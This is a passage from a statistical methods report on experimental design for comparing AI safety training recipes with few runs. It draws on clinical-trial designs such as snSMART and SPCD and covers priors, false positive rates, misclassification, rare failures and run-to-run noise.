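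An informative prior from earlier runs can mislead if the situation has changed. Suppose recipe A worked in eight of ten runs on last year's model and now works in one of four. If the prior counts the old runs in full, the estimated response rate is 64%, far above the 25% seen in the new runs. A mixture prior puts, say, half its weight on the old results and half on a uniform distribution, and the new data shift weight towards the half that predicted them better. In this example, the weight on the old results falls from 50% to 18%, and the estimate is 39%. If three of the four new runs had succeeded, the weight would have risen to 63%. Four runs can't change the weight very much unless they conflict strongly with the old results.

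Kidwell and colleagues use a mixture prior in their example of a trial for progressive supranuclear palsy. Compared with the conventional design, their alternative keeps 85 patients on the drug but cuts the placebo group from 85 to 43 and makes up the difference with placebo data from three earlier trials. Patients in those trials worsened by 10.5 to 11.4 points in a year on a disability scale. The resulting prior has a mean of 10.8 and a standard deviation of 1.19, so it carries about as much information as 45 patients, roughly the number removed from the placebo group. The mixture puts half its weight on this prior and half on a very wide one.

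By a rough calculation, the weight on the old data rises to 86% if the new placebo patients also worsen by 11 points, and falls to 5% if they worsen by 16 points. The analysis is most vulnerable between these cases, when the new patients differ enough from the old ones to bias the result but not enough to sharply reduce the weight on the old data.

Kidwell and colleagues declare success if the posterior probability of a benefit exceeds 97.5%, which corresponds to a one-sided false positive rate of 2.5%. With the mixture prior, the actual rate reaches 6.3% in the worst case, but power rises by up to 14% over the conventional design when the old and new placebo patients are alike. The prior built only from the old trials has a much higher false positive rate when old and new data conflict. Kidwell and colleagues say the acceptable rate has to be judged for each trial, according to how likely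 such a conflict is.

### Checking false positive rates in advance

With very few runs, a team can check a Bayesian rule by listing every possible outcome. Suppose it compares two recipes with four runs each, uses uniform priors, and declares a winner when the probability that one recipe beats the other exceeds 97.5%. The rule then declares a winner when the recipes' success counts are 4 and 0, 4 and 1, or 3 and 0. If both recipes have a true success rate of 50%, it declares a false winner 7.0% of the time, which is the highest rate for any shared success rate and exceeds the usual 5% cap. Fisher's test has a false positive rate of at most 0.8%.

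The Bayesian rule also has much more power. If one recipe works in 90% of runs and the other in 30%, the Bayesian rule detects the difference 50% of the time, compared with 16% for Fisher's test. A team choosing between recipes for its next experiment might well accept a false positive rate of 7% for about three times the power, but a team that has to show a regulator or the public that a safety measure works probably should not.

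The joint stage model is too complicated for the team to list every outcome by hand, so they would simulate the trial instead. They would set all three response rates to the same value, send twelve simulated units through both stages, fit the model, and record whether the result meets the rule for declaring a winner. They would repeat this thousands of times for several response rates and values of β_0. The simulations should include values that are unlikely under the prior and cases in which one recipe primes models for another, because the false positive rate is most likely to rise there.

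US regulators now ask drug companies for this kind of check. FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), draft guidance published in January, covers trials that rely on a Bayesian analysis for their main conclusion. It is non-binding, and no final version appears to have followed. Ji (2026), in *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials*, interprets it as mainly asking for explicit success criteria, well-justified priors, transparent computation and advance evaluation of error rates, often by simulation. The guidance doesn't apply to AI developers, but a safety team could follow all of these recommendations with little effort.

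FDA has already accepted an analysis of this type. In 2022 it approved Rebyota, a treatment that prevents recurrent gut infections, after a late-stage trial whose main analysis formally included data from an earlier trial. In announcing the draft, FDA said Bayesian methods may be especially valuable for rare and paediatric diseases, where there are few patients.

Statisticians disagree about how safe it is to rely on Bayesian priors. Undark's *Why the FDA Is Embracing Old Math for New Drugs* (2026) quotes Frank Harrell, who advised the FDA on the draft and attributes resistance partly to a lack of Bayesian training. Sander Greenland worries that priors will let researchers massage their data towards the result they want. The risk is greater for a team with twelve runs, because its prior carries more weight and it may have a favourite recipe. Publishing the prior and the success rule before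 the runs start removes most of the opportunity to do this.

### Comparing three recipes at once

The simplest way to keep the overall false positive rate at 5% across three comparisons is the Bonferroni correction, which requires a p-value below 0.05/3, or 0.0167, for each. With an exact test, this takes at least five runs per recipe. With four, the p-value is 0.029 even if every run of one recipe beats every run of the other. Holm's method also requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.0167, but it is less strict for the others, requiring the next to be below 0.025 and the last below 0.05.

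Researchers can choose enough seeds for a result to remain significant after correction for multiple comparisons. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) applies Holm's method to six planned comparisons with eight paired seeds. If all eight differences have the same sign, the exact p-value is 2/256, or 0.0078, and six times that is 0.047. With seven seeds, the same calculation gives 0.094, so no comparison could have been significant at the 0.05 level after correction.

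With three recipes, the team can use a better procedure. It first tests for any difference among the three at the 5% level and, if it finds one, tests each pair at 5% with no further correction. This limits the overall false-positive rate to 5%. If all three recipes are equal, the first test limits the error. If only two are equal, only one of the pairwise tests can give a false positive. With four or more recipes, the procedure needs extra steps because several pairs can be equal even when the recipes are not all equal.

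Suppose C had succeeded in all four first-stage runs and A and B in none. The overall p-value would be 3/495, or 0.006, and the p-value for C against each of A and B would be 0.029. Neither comparison would be significant after a Bonferroni or Holm correction. In the actual example, the two-stage randomisation test gives an overall p-value of 0.098, so the team would stop there and report no significant difference.

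Zhang and colleagues apply a different correction, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, to 60 tests, of which 50 remain significant. It limits the expected share of false findings among those declared significant, which suits a large exploratory set. With three comparisons and one recipe to choose, the team probably cares more about avoiding any false claim. The 60 tests also use the test programs as the units, so they don't account for variation between training runs.

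Bayesian rules can also produce too many false winners. If all three recipes work in half of runs, the 97.5% rule with four runs each produces at least one false winner 17% of the time. Raising the threshold to 99% cuts this to 2.2%, but the rule then loses its extra power because it picks a winner only when one recipe works in all four runs and another in none.

The team can instead report the probability that each recipe is the best of the three. For C, this is 88% after both stages, with uniform priors and β_0 fixed at 1. The team can also shrink the estimates towards each other. The FDA draft describes this for subgroups of patients, where each group's estimate becomes a weighted average of its own result and the overall result. Shrinkage counters the luck that tends to inflate the best-looking recipe's result. The weights depend on how much the recipes truly differ, which is hard to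 estimate from three recipes with four runs each, so the prior would again largely determine the weights.

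## Binary responses and wrongly classified responses

In the three-configuration snSMART, researchers use a yes-or-no response both to compare the configurations by response rate and to decide which units get a second random assignment. A trial can use a different measure for each purpose. ENGAGE, a SMART for people dependent on alcohol or cocaine, re-randomised patients who had attended no therapy sessions in weeks 7 and 8. Artman, Ertefaie and colleagues (2020), in *Bayesian Set of Best Dynamic Treatment Regimes and Sample Size Determination*, reanalysed 148 ENGAGE patients and compared the treatment strategies by days of drinking and cocaine use. ARAMIS and the safety team use a single criterion for both, so a badly measured response affects the comparison and the second stage.

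### Sample sizes for a yes-or-no outcome

For a single-stage design, the usual formula for the number of units per configuration is:

n = (z_α + z_β)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two response rates. For a 90% interval and 80% power, the z terms are 1.645 and 0.842, and the square of their sum is 6.18. If the best configuration works in 50% of units and the runner-up in 25%, the formula gives 6.18 × 0.4375 / 0.0625, which rounds up to 44 units.

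Kidwell's slides for the FDA workshop, the source of the earlier 84-patient example, give snSMART sample sizes for this case and two others. The target is the same, about 80% power for a 90% credible interval. In each case, the third configuration has the same response rate as the runner-up.

| Best rate | Runner-up | Single-stage units per configuration | snSMART units per configuration | snSMART total | Simulated snSMART power |
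|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 44 | 28 | 84 | 78% |
| 40% | 20% | 62 | 46 | 138 | 81% |
| 50% | 30% | 72 | 48 | 144 | 82% |

The snSMART needs 26% to 36% fewer units, although its priors may account for some of the reduction. It still needs 84 to 144 units in total, even though these scenarios all have large gaps between the best two configurations.

The snSMART needs fewer units than the single-stage design, but it may not use less compute. In the first scenario, about 56 of its 84 units would fail and start a second configuration, which makes about 140 stages of training, against 132 for the single-stage design. In the other two scenarios, the totals are about 239 stages against 186, and 235 against 216. If a second stage takes as much compute as a first, the snSMART uses more compute in all three scenarios.

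Safety recipes that usually work are harder to tell apart. If one works in 90% of runs and the other in 80%, the formula gives 155 runs of each. An snSMART would not reduce this number much, because few runs would fail and enter the second stage.

### Cutting a score at a threshold

Many yes-or-no outcomes start as scores. If the criterion is refusing 95% of harmful requests, models that refuse 94% and 60% both count as failures, and the large difference between them is lost. At the same workshop, the statistician Nigel Stallard advised rare-disease researchers to avoid dichotomising continuous outcomes (cutting them into two categories) when the clinical question allows.

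The loss is easy to calculate when scores follow a normal distribution and the difference between configurations is small. The efficiency of the pass-or-fail comparison, relative to a comparison of average scores, is:

φ(z)² / [p(1 − p)]

In this formula, p is the share of units that pass, z is the distance of the threshold from the average in standard deviations, and φ(z) is the height of the normal curve at that point. A small increase in every score changes the pass rate by an amount proportional to φ(z), and p(1 − p) is the variance of a pass-or-fail result. With a threshold at the median, φ(0)² is 1/(2π) and p(1 − p) is 1/4, so the efficiency is 2/π, or 64%. The efficiency is lower when the threshold is further from the median.

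| Share of units that pass | Efficiency | Units needed to match the full score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 64% | 1.6 times as many |
| 75% (or 25%) | 54% | 1.9 times as many |
| 90% (or 10%) | 34% | 2.9 times as many |
| 95% (or 5%) | 22% | 4.5 times as many |

To demonstrate a method for binary outcomes, Artman and colleagues split ENGAGE's substance-use measure at its 25th percentile. If the log of the measure was roughly normal, the binary outcomes from their 148 patients gave about as much information as the original scores from 80 patients would have.

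The penalty is smaller when the recipes differ a lot. Suppose the average scores of two recipes are one standard deviation apart. By the same kind of calculation, comparing averages requires 13 runs of each recipe, while counting the runs that pass a threshold midway between the averages requires 18. With a lower threshold, which 90% of the better recipe's runs pass, the number rises to 25. The normal approximation behind these figures is rough for so few runs, but the ordering should hold.

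If a developer would refuse to release any model that scores below 95%, the pass rate matters more than the average score. A recipe with a higher average but an occasional terrible run could be the worse choice. Refusal rates also bunch up near 100%, where a normal distribution fits badly, though converting them to log odds helps. A team can report both the scores and the pass rate, as long as it decides in advance which one it will use to choose a recipe.

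For the snSMART with a placebo and two doses, Fang, Tamura and colleagues extended the joint stage model to scores, so that it estimates means instead of response rates. In Kidwell's slides, a single-stage design needs 46 to 50 participants, presumably per group, to reach about 80% power, while the snSMART needs 31. The snSMART needs 20 if each participant's scores in the two stages are more strongly correlated, probably because comparisons within the same person then cancel more of the stable differences between people. In a third scenario, with more variance, the snSMART needs 34 and the single-stage design needs 50.

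### Models on the wrong side of the threshold

Suppose a model counts as a responder if its pass rate on a safety test is at least 90%, and one run produces a model whose true pass rate is 88%. If the team tests this model on 100 prompts, it has a 33% chance of passing 90 or more and being wrongly classified as a responder. With 1,000 prompts, the chance falls to 2.7%. Getting the chance below 5% takes about 750 prompts.

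Extra prompts help less for models whose true pass rate is closer to the threshold. A model with a true pass rate of 89.5% still has about a 33% chance of passing the test with 1,000 prompts. The test can also wrongly fail a model, as happens 18% of the time with 100 prompts and a true pass rate of 92%.

Passing scores are also higher, on average, than the models' true rates. When the 88% model passes a 100-prompt test, it scores 91.5% on average. A team that wants to report how safe its responders are should test them again on new prompts.

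Wrong classifications shrink the measured gap between configurations. If the test correctly identifies a share Se of the models that meet the criterion and a share Sp of those that don't, the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by (Se + Sp − 1). If the test misclassifies 15% of each group, true response rates of 50% and 25% are measured as 50% and 32.5%, and the gap falls from 25 points to 17.5. The single-stage design would then need 95 units per configuration instead of 44.

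In the second stage, wrong classifications can also make a useless recipe look effective. Suppose recipe A truly works in half of 100 runs. With the same test, the team would label 50 runs as non-responders, but 7 or 8 of those models would be fine. If the team then adds recipe B to all 50, and B has no effect, about a quarter will pass the next test and B will seem to have fixed them. Most of the 7 or 8 fine models will pass, and so will some of the true failures, by luck.

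Models misjudged as non-responders inflate the results of "continue" and "add" equally, because both options start from those models, so comparing the two is still fair. "Roll back and switch" starts from the earlier checkpoint and gets no such boost, which biases the comparison against it. The team could measure the boost by retesting a small group of failed models without further training.

If the team rolls back instead, a noisy test makes a first failure less informative, which pushes the linkage parameter β_0 towards 1. In the earlier example with easy and hard models, β_0 was 0.64 with a perfect test and would be 0.82 with 15% errors in each direction. A team that bases its prior for β_0 on old records should therefore check that the old runs used a similar test.

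### The sequential parallel comparison design

Psychiatric researchers have argued for years about misclassified responses in a similar design, the sequential parallel comparison design (SPCD). Many people in trials of treatments for depression or pain improve on a placebo, which makes a drug's benefit harder to detect, so the SPCD tries to remove these placebo responders. Researchers typically start by assigning two patients to placebo for every one on the drug. After the first stage, they re-randomise only the placebo patients who have not improved enough, about half to the drug and half to placebo again. They then take a weighted average of the drug's advantage over placebo in the two stages, with the weight fixed in advance.

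This average has the same form as the weighted statistic in the original ARAMIS plan. The resemblance is probably not a coincidence, since Roy Tamura co-wrote a 2011 paper on estimating treatment effects in the SPCD, five years before introducing the snSMART.

Xconomy's *The Placebo Effect Is Hobbling New Psychiatric Drugs. What Can Stop It?* (2019) reports that the psychiatrist Maurizio Fava and the biostatistician David Schoenfeld invented the SPCD in the early 2000s. Fava, who receives a share of the licence fees, said the design gives the equivalent of 50% more patients and reduces the placebo response by up to 70%. He counted at least 20 completed trials that used it. The FDA first had to consider the design in 2018, in Alkermes's application for a depression drug. Fava considered two of the three SPCD trials clearly positive, but FDA staff warned of "unresolved statistical questions"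 about how to analyse the design.

Stockton, Santacatterina and colleagues (2025), in *Clarifying identification and estimation of treatment effects*, work out what the SPCD's estimates measure. They assume that some patients truly respond to placebo and others do not, and that everyone would do equally well on the drug. The first-stage estimate is the drug's average advantage in all patients, which an ordinary trial also gives. The second-stage estimate is meant to be its advantage in people who do not respond to placebo, but its expected value is:

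Δ_NR − q × Δ_placebo

Δ_NR is the drug's advantage in true placebo non-responders, Δ_placebo is the extra improvement that placebo responders get from placebo, and q is the share of true placebo responders among the re-randomised patients. If the threshold sorted patients perfectly, q would be zero.

Suppose the drug beats placebo by 10 points in true non-responders, and half of all patients are placebo responders, who gain 8 points from placebo. The drug's advantage is then 2 points in placebo responders and 6 points across all patients. If 30% of the re-randomised patients are really placebo responders, the drug's average advantage in the second stage is 7.6 points. Weighting the two stages equally gives 6.8 points, which matches neither the 10 points for non-responders nor the 6 points for all patients. Even if every re-randomised patient were a true non-responder, the weighted average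 would be 8 points.

Stockton and colleagues confirmed this with 10,000 simulated trials for each combination of placebo effect and random variation. Half of the simulated patients were true placebo responders, and the simulation classified patients as responders if their improvement was above the placebo group's median. When the random variation in outcomes is as large as the placebo effect, 31% of the re-randomised patients are true responders. When the variation is ten times as large, the figure is 48%, close to the 50% expected by chance. The second-stage estimate then moves towards the effect in all patients, and the second stage does little more than repeat the first.

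The paper concludes that the usual SPCD estimators "do not target meaningful treatment effects". That is a fair description of the weighted average, but the second-stage estimate is easier to defend. Defenders of the design have argued that it is unbiased when its target is properly understood, and randomisation does make it a fair estimate of the drug's effect in patients who scored below the threshold. But which patients fall in that group depends on the threshold and on how noisy the measurement was, so another trial with a noisier scale would estimate a different effect, and a doctor could not easily say which patients the result applies to.

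Cui, Ogbagaber and Hung (2019) replied to such a defence in *Rejoinder to "Statistical inference problems in sequential parallel comparison designs"*, saying that selecting non-responders by a threshold may bias the estimated effect in either placebo non-responders or the whole population. They also showed that a standard regression test can find a difference when the expected effect is zero in both groups, if the treatments differ in some other way, such as the spread of outcomes. Two training recipes could easily differ like this, with the same average score but different amounts of variation between runs.

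The design is still used despite these objections. *Rationale and Design for the BLOCK-SAH Study* describes a trial of a nerve block for headache after a type of brain haemorrhage. The investigators chose the SPCD because it gets more data from the same number of patients, and because they expected a large placebo effect when the placebo was a saline injection and patients rated their own pain.

The snSMART is less exposed to this problem than the original ARAMIS statistic, because it estimates the response rate of a new unit and its linkage parameters allow for the difference between new and failed units. The ARAMIS statistic averages the gap between the drugs among all patients with the gap among patients who had already failed on a drug. If the gap differs between those groups, the average does not estimate it correctly for either group.

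### Reducing classification errors

One approach is to allow for uncertainty in the classification. Rybin, Lew and colleagues (2018) warn in *Placebo Response as a Latent Characteristic* that a simple cut-off may misclassify patients and bias the results. They treat placebo response as a hidden characteristic and carry the uncertainty about it into the estimate of the drug's effect. As Stockton and colleagues describe the method, it models patients' outcomes as a mixture of two overlapping normal distributions, one for responders and one for non-responders. The safety team could not use this method because a dozen units are too few to estimate both distributions. A later version sampled each patient's status from such a model and then treated it as known, and its estimates were biased in simulations.

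AI researchers have a simpler option, because they can measure a saved model's pass rate as precisely as they like by testing it on more prompts. Trialists cannot check how often their threshold is wrong, since nobody can observe whether a patient is a true placebo responder. An AI team could test every model on 100 prompts, then test those that score between, say, 82% and 97% on another 2,000. Most clear successes and failures would need only the short test.

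Copying a model also helps show whether the configuration caused the response. Liu (2025), in *Response to letter to the editor*, argues that the usual Alzheimer's trial, in which each patient gets either the drug or the placebo, cannot measure how much of a patient's change the treatment caused. A patient who improves on the drug might have improved without it. With a model, a team can train one copy with recipe A and another with the same amount of neutral data, then compare them. If both pass the test, there is little reason to attribute that run's response to A.

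Hartman and colleagues' mapping function, which turns a unit's first-stage score into its probability of staying on the first configuration, deals with the threshold itself. The safety team could use, for example:

probability of staying = 1 / (1 + e^((90 − s)/2))

Here s is the model's score in percent. A model that scores 80% would have a less than 1% chance of staying on its recipe, compared with 27% for a model that scores 88% and 92% for one that scores 95%. Answering one prompt correctly by luck would then change a model's chances slightly instead of deciding its assignment.

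The function also lets the team compare staying with switching fairly at the same score, which a strict threshold does not. Among models that score 88%, for example, chance alone decides which stay and which switch. Because the team knows each model's probability of switching, it can correct for unequal chances by giving more weight to models that received an unlikely assignment. The drawback is that some models leave a configuration that was working. That would be hard to justify to a patient who was responding well, but with a model it uses only compute, since the team can keep a copy of the original. With twelve runs, however, the comparison would depend on the one or two models with scores near the middle.

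A fix that takes fewer resources is to classify models with one set of prompts and compare configurations with another. Lucky scores on the first set then affect only which models switch, and do not inflate the results the team reports.

### When no failures appear

Safety teams often look for rare failures and may see none. Kidwell and colleagues call this the "zero-numerator problem" and say that traditional methods are overly conservative here. If none of n independent trials fails, the standard upper 95% limit on the failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n when n is above about 30.

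The upper limit on the failure rate depends on whether the team counts prompts or training runs. If one model gives no harmful answers to 1,000 prompts, its true rate of harmful answers is probably below 0.3%. But if four runs of a recipe all produce safe models, the share of runs that go wrong could still be as high as 53%. The team would need 29 runs without a failure to show that fewer than 10% go wrong.

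A small test can easily miss a real problem. Dubiński and colleagues found that 0.41% of answers were misaligned when they used a coding prompt. At that rate, a test of 100 prompts would produce no misaligned answers 66% of the time, if answers are independent.

Bayesian methods always give an estimate, but with no failures it comes mostly from the prior. After four clean runs, a uniform prior gives an average failure rate of 17%, with an upper 95% limit of 45%. A prior equivalent to twenty runs with one failure gives an average of 4% and an upper limit of 12%. That limit was already 15% before the experiment, so the four runs hardly changed it. A team with good records from similar recipes might reasonably use the second prior, but it should not present the 12% as a finding from the new runs.

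Some standard calculations fail when a group has no responses. The log-Poisson model uses the logarithm of each response rate, and the logarithm of zero is undefined. The weighted Z statistic with separate variances treats a rate of zero as if it were known exactly. In the twelve-unit example, neither of the two units that moved to A responded, so the formula gave A's second-stage rate a variance of zero. Artman and colleagues avoid both problems by giving each treatment sequence's response rate a uniform prior and sampling from the posterior. A sequence with no responses among six patients then has a posterior mean response rate of one in eight instead of zero, and the odds ratios stay finite.

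No method can rank two recipes if neither has failed. When failures are rare, comparing recipes takes very large samples. If one recipe fails in 2% of runs and another in 1%, the two-proportion formula gives more than 1,800 runs of each. If no run fails in the first stage of an snSMART, there are none to re-randomise, so the design becomes single-stage.

When failures are rare, the team could measure something more common. It could score how close each model comes to failing, for example by the probability it gives to a harmful answer, and compare the averages. Or it could use harder prompts. If ordinary prompts cause a failure once in 1,000 answers and adversarial ones cause it once in 20, the team needs about 3,000 ordinary prompts to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure, but only 59 adversarial ones. Using adversarial prompts works only if the recipe that does better on them also does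 better in ordinary use, which the team would have to check on models with enough failures on both kinds of prompt.

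## Noise between runs and noise in the evaluation

If the safety team compares average refusal rates instead of counting the runs that pass, it needs to know how much those averages vary by chance. Both run noise and evaluation noise contribute to this variation, and extra prompts reduce only evaluation noise.

### When more prompts stop helping

Suppose the team trains n runs of a recipe and tests each on m prompts. The variance of the recipe's average score is:

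(σ_run² + σ_prompt²/m) / n

Here σ_run is the standard deviation of the models' true scores across runs, and σ_prompt is the standard deviation of a single answer. For a pass-or-fail answer with pass rate p, σ_prompt² is p(1 − p), so at a 90% refusal rate σ_prompt is 30 percentage points.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, measured a σ_run of about 4.4 points when they fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter model. With that much run noise and a 90% refusal rate, the standard error of a recipe's average is:

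| Runs | Prompts per run | Share of variance from evaluation | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100 | 32% | 2.66 |
| 4 | 500 | 9% | 2.30 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 4% | 2.25 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 0.5% | 2.21 |
| 8 | 100 | 32% | 1.88 |

Going from 100 to 500 prompts per run makes the average slightly more precise, and going from 500 to 10,000 hardly helps at all. Eight runs with 100 prompts each need only 800 answers but give a more precise average than four runs with 10,000 prompts each.

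Run noise and evaluation noise are equal when m, the number of prompts per run, is σ_prompt²/σ_run², which is 46 here. With ten times as many prompts, evaluation adds only 10% to the variance between runs. If σ_run were 2.5 points, the two would be equal at 144 prompts, so extra prompts help more when runs vary less. If a run costs as much as testing k prompts, the most efficient number of prompts per run is (σ_prompt/σ_run) × √k, or about 680 when k = 10,000. A team that wants to know whether one particular model passes a threshold may need far more prompts, because run noise doesn't matter for that question.

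The formula treats the prompts as independent, so it understates the noise if many of them come from the same template. With 1,000 prompts from 50 templates and a correlation of 0.2 between answers within a template, the test is only about as precise as one with 210 independent prompts. Teams also usually give every run the same prompts, so an unusually hard set lowers every score. The formula doesn't cover this, but most of the effect cancels out when the team compares recipes.

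### Seeds per configuration

To detect a true difference of Δ between two configurations, a single-stage design needs this many runs of each:

n = 2(z_α + z_β)² × (σ_run² + σ_prompt²/m) / Δ²

With a two-sided false positive rate of 5% and 80% power, (z_α + z_β)² is 7.85. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, applies this formula without the evaluation term to reinforcement learning on one or a few GPUs. The run noise was about 5 points, so detecting gains of 5, 3 and 2 points takes 16, 44 and 99 seeds per configuration. The table also gives this calculation for two other measurements of run noise. The first is the 2.5 points that Ruellan and Benavides-Prado found for attack success over three seeds.

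| Run noise | Gain of 5 points | Gain of 3 points | Gain of 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 points (attack success after fine-tuning) | 4 | 11 | 25 |
| 4.4 points (Kirouane and Petrocheilos, reasoning in Greek) | 13 | 34 | 76 |
| 5 points (Verma, reinforcement learning) | 16 | 44 | 99 |

Halving the difference quadruples the number of runs needed. Evaluation noise can also increase that number. In the first row, with only 100 prompts per run and a 90% refusal rate, the number of seeds rises from 4 to 10.

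The smallest numbers are too optimistic because the formula ignores the wider intervals that small samples need. With four runs per recipe and run noise of 2.5 points, a t-test has about 65% power to detect a true gap of 5 points, instead of 80%. For 80% power with the same number of runs, the gap would have to be about 6 points, or about 10.5 points if run noise is 4.4.

The formula requires the standard deviation between independent runs. Verma warns against substituting the variation between checkpoints of one run, or the margin of error from a finite test set, since neither measures how much a new seed would change the result.

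Reducing run noise can take less compute than adding runs. In one of Verma's comparisons, a 4-bit version of the training setup had about a third of the run noise of the 16-bit version. The number of seeds needed scales with the square of the noise, so it fell from 56 to about 7. But the conclusion would then apply only to the quieter setup, and a team deploying a different one would have to assume that the recipes rank the same way there.

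### How much runs vary

Kirouane and Petrocheilos fine-tuned Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to reason in Greek, and for several weeks they compared training data and recipes using one run each. They then retrained one configuration with two more seeds. The three runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on a set of 1,000 questions, a range of 7.7 points. Every difference they had measured between data sets or recipes was smaller than that, and they withdrew five conclusions, though the largest differences exceeded the three scores' standard deviation of 4.4 points.

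They estimated that a comparison with 90% power would need about 11 seeds per configuration to detect a 6.3-point effect and 40 to detect a 3.2-point effect, which was beyond their budget. These figures are very rough, because the 95% interval for the standard deviation runs from 2.3 to 27.7 points. Over that range, detecting the 6.3-point effect could take anywhere from 3 to about 400 seeds per configuration.

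Two runs scored about 76 and the third scored almost 8 points lower. The low-scoring run gave no answer in the requested format on 41% of questions, compared with 10% and 3% for the others. This may mean that runs occasionally go wrong, rather than that all of them vary a little, but three runs are too few to tell. The difference matters for safety because a recipe that usually works and sometimes fails badly can have the same standard deviation as one whose results always vary a little, and a developer would probably want to treat them differently.

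Run noise also depends on what the team measures. In the same three runs, the model reasoned in Greek almost every time, and its typical reasoning length stayed between 132 and 152 words. One accuracy effect did hold up, a 6.9-point difference tied to a second phase of training that added examples with direct answers and no reasoning. That comparison used 15 separately trained models instead of a single pair (p = 0.0008).

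In *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, Sengupta (2026) estimated run noise without repeating any runs. The study tested five changes to a small language model with about 51.5 million active parameters, training 16 of the 32 possible combinations. That is enough to estimate the effect of each change and each pair of changes. With one run per combination, the study had no spare runs for measuring noise directly, so Sengupta first used a standard method that assumes most of the effects are zero and treats the spread of their estimates as noise.

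This gave a run noise of about 0.020 nats (a unit of prediction error). Sengupta then repeated every combination with a second seed, and the differences between repeats gave 0.0036 nats, almost six times less. Many of the changes worked, so the first method had counted real effects as noise. With the first estimate, only three of the five changes had a clear effect. The repeated runs also showed a benefit from extra normalisation layers and several interactions between changes.

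The error could go the other way if the three safety recipes happened to score alike, because the spread between them would then suggest very little noise. The safety team should instead estimate noise from runs of the same recipe and pool the estimates, as Sengupta did. Four runs of each of the three recipes give nine degrees of freedom and a 95% interval for σ_run of 0.7 to 1.8 times the estimate, compared with 0.6 to 3.7 times for four runs of one recipe. Pooling assumes that every recipe is equally noisy, which would be wrong if only one of them sometimes fails badly.

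The variance between runs' measured scores includes evaluation noise, so the team subtracts σ_prompt²/m from it to estimate σ_run². If each run is tested on 100 prompts and refuses about 90% of the time, evaluation noise contributes a variance of about 9. If the scores have a standard deviation of 5 points across runs, σ_run is then about √(25 − 9), or 4 points. With few runs, the estimate of σ_run² can be negative, which means only that the data are too sparse to separate run noise from evaluation noise.

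### Run noise in fairness and safety measures

A model's behaviour on unusual inputs can vary more between runs than its ordinary benchmark scores do. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, fine-tuned a speech recognition model, Granite-Speech-2B, with six seeds. The six word error rates differed by at most 0.04 points on held-out recordings similar to the training data, but by up to 8.57 points on Common Voice, a more varied collection. The run with the lowest error rate on the held-out recordings had the highest on Common Voice.

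The runs also differed in how unequally the model performed across groups. For Black speakers, the group with the highest error rate, results from the six runs spanned 4.68 points. The 95% interval from one run, which reflects only the choice of test recordings, was 1.76 points wide.

Ginjala and colleagues then tested whether more evaluation data would help. They measured the error rate for the worst-served accent group divided by the rate for the best-served group. Expanding the test set from 2,333 recordings to 8,998 and balancing it across accents made the interval for this ratio nine times narrower, but the standard deviation between seeds fell only from 1.27 to 1.22. A team that looked only at the interval would have overestimated how much more reliable its result had become.

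They calculated that detecting a difference of 0.5 in this ratio with 80% power would take 3 seeds per configuration for gender, 5 for ethnicity and 94 for accent. With about twice as much training data, the number for ethnicity fell to one. They describe these figures as accurate only to an order of magnitude and advise estimating them again for each training setup.

All six runs started from identical weights, so initialisation can't explain the variation between them. Turning off dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, left at least 78% of that variation. The order of the training data is probably the main cause, although some hardware randomness was uncontrolled. Restoring a checkpoint therefore won't remove run noise if the new run uses a different data order.

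Safety tests may behave like the fairness measures, though this is an inference from speech recognition. Harmful requests, especially disguised ones, often differ from the examples used to check training, so runs with nearly identical validation scores could still comply with them at different rates. The direct evidence from Ruellan and Benavides-Prado is a standard deviation estimated from three seeds, whose 95% interval is 1.3 to 15.7 points. One of Dubiński and colleagues' ten runs failed to avoid the unwanted persona, which suggests that occasional runs may also do badly on some safety outcomes.

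### Evaluation noise that remains

The same model can score differently when tested twice on the same questions. In *ReasonBENCH*, Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues (2025) repeated each evaluation 30 times to compare ten ways of prompting a model to reason and, separately, twelve models. On one question-answering benchmark, the best prompting method beat its closest competitor in only 77% of head-to-head runs. If the scores were roughly normal, the gap between the two methods was about one standard deviation of a single evaluation.

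Setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always picks its most likely next word, did not remove this variation. In several cases the scores varied more at zero than at 0.7. The researchers used commercial services that do not guarantee identical results for identical requests, and many of their methods chain calls together, so one early difference can change everything after it. A team that runs its own model on single-turn refusal prompts would probably see less variation, and it can check by running the same evaluation a few times.

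A small test can mislead a team choosing the best checkpoint. Verma reports that a search agent scored 66.7% on about 36 trivia questions and 55.6% on 500. With 36 questions, the 95% margin of error near a 50% score is about 16 points, so the checkpoint that looks best often scored highest by luck.

Differences in how the team runs the evaluation add another kind of error, and more prompts do not reduce it. Two 500-question evaluations of another search-agent checkpoint gave 30.8% and 23.1%, a larger gap than sample size would normally explain, and Verma had not found the reason. In a two-stage experiment, the team should fix the prompts, grader and decoding settings before the first stage. Otherwise a change in the test would look like a difference between first-stage and second-stage response rates.

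### Two results from one unit

In an snSMART, a non-responder gives two results, and they tend to resemble each other. To see why, the team can split run noise into a part that stays with the unit, σ_unit², and a part that is new in each stage, σ_stage². If each unit is a separately pretrained model, some are easier to make safe than others, and that difference lasts through both stages. The order of the fine-tuning data is new each time. With the same configuration effects for every unit and no carry-over, the correlation between a unit's two scores is:

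ρ = σ_unit² / (σ_unit² + σ_stage² + σ_prompt²/m)

If every run starts from the same base model and the team rolls back after a failure, σ_unit and the correlation are both zero. Noisier tests also reduce the correlation.

For yes-or-no outcomes, the correlation between a unit's results under two configurations determines the linkage parameter β_0. Suppose both configurations have the same response rate π, and the correlation is φ. A unit that failed under the first configuration then responds to the other with probability π(1 − φ), so β_0 is 1 − φ. In the earlier example with easy and hard models, β_0 was 0.64, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.36.

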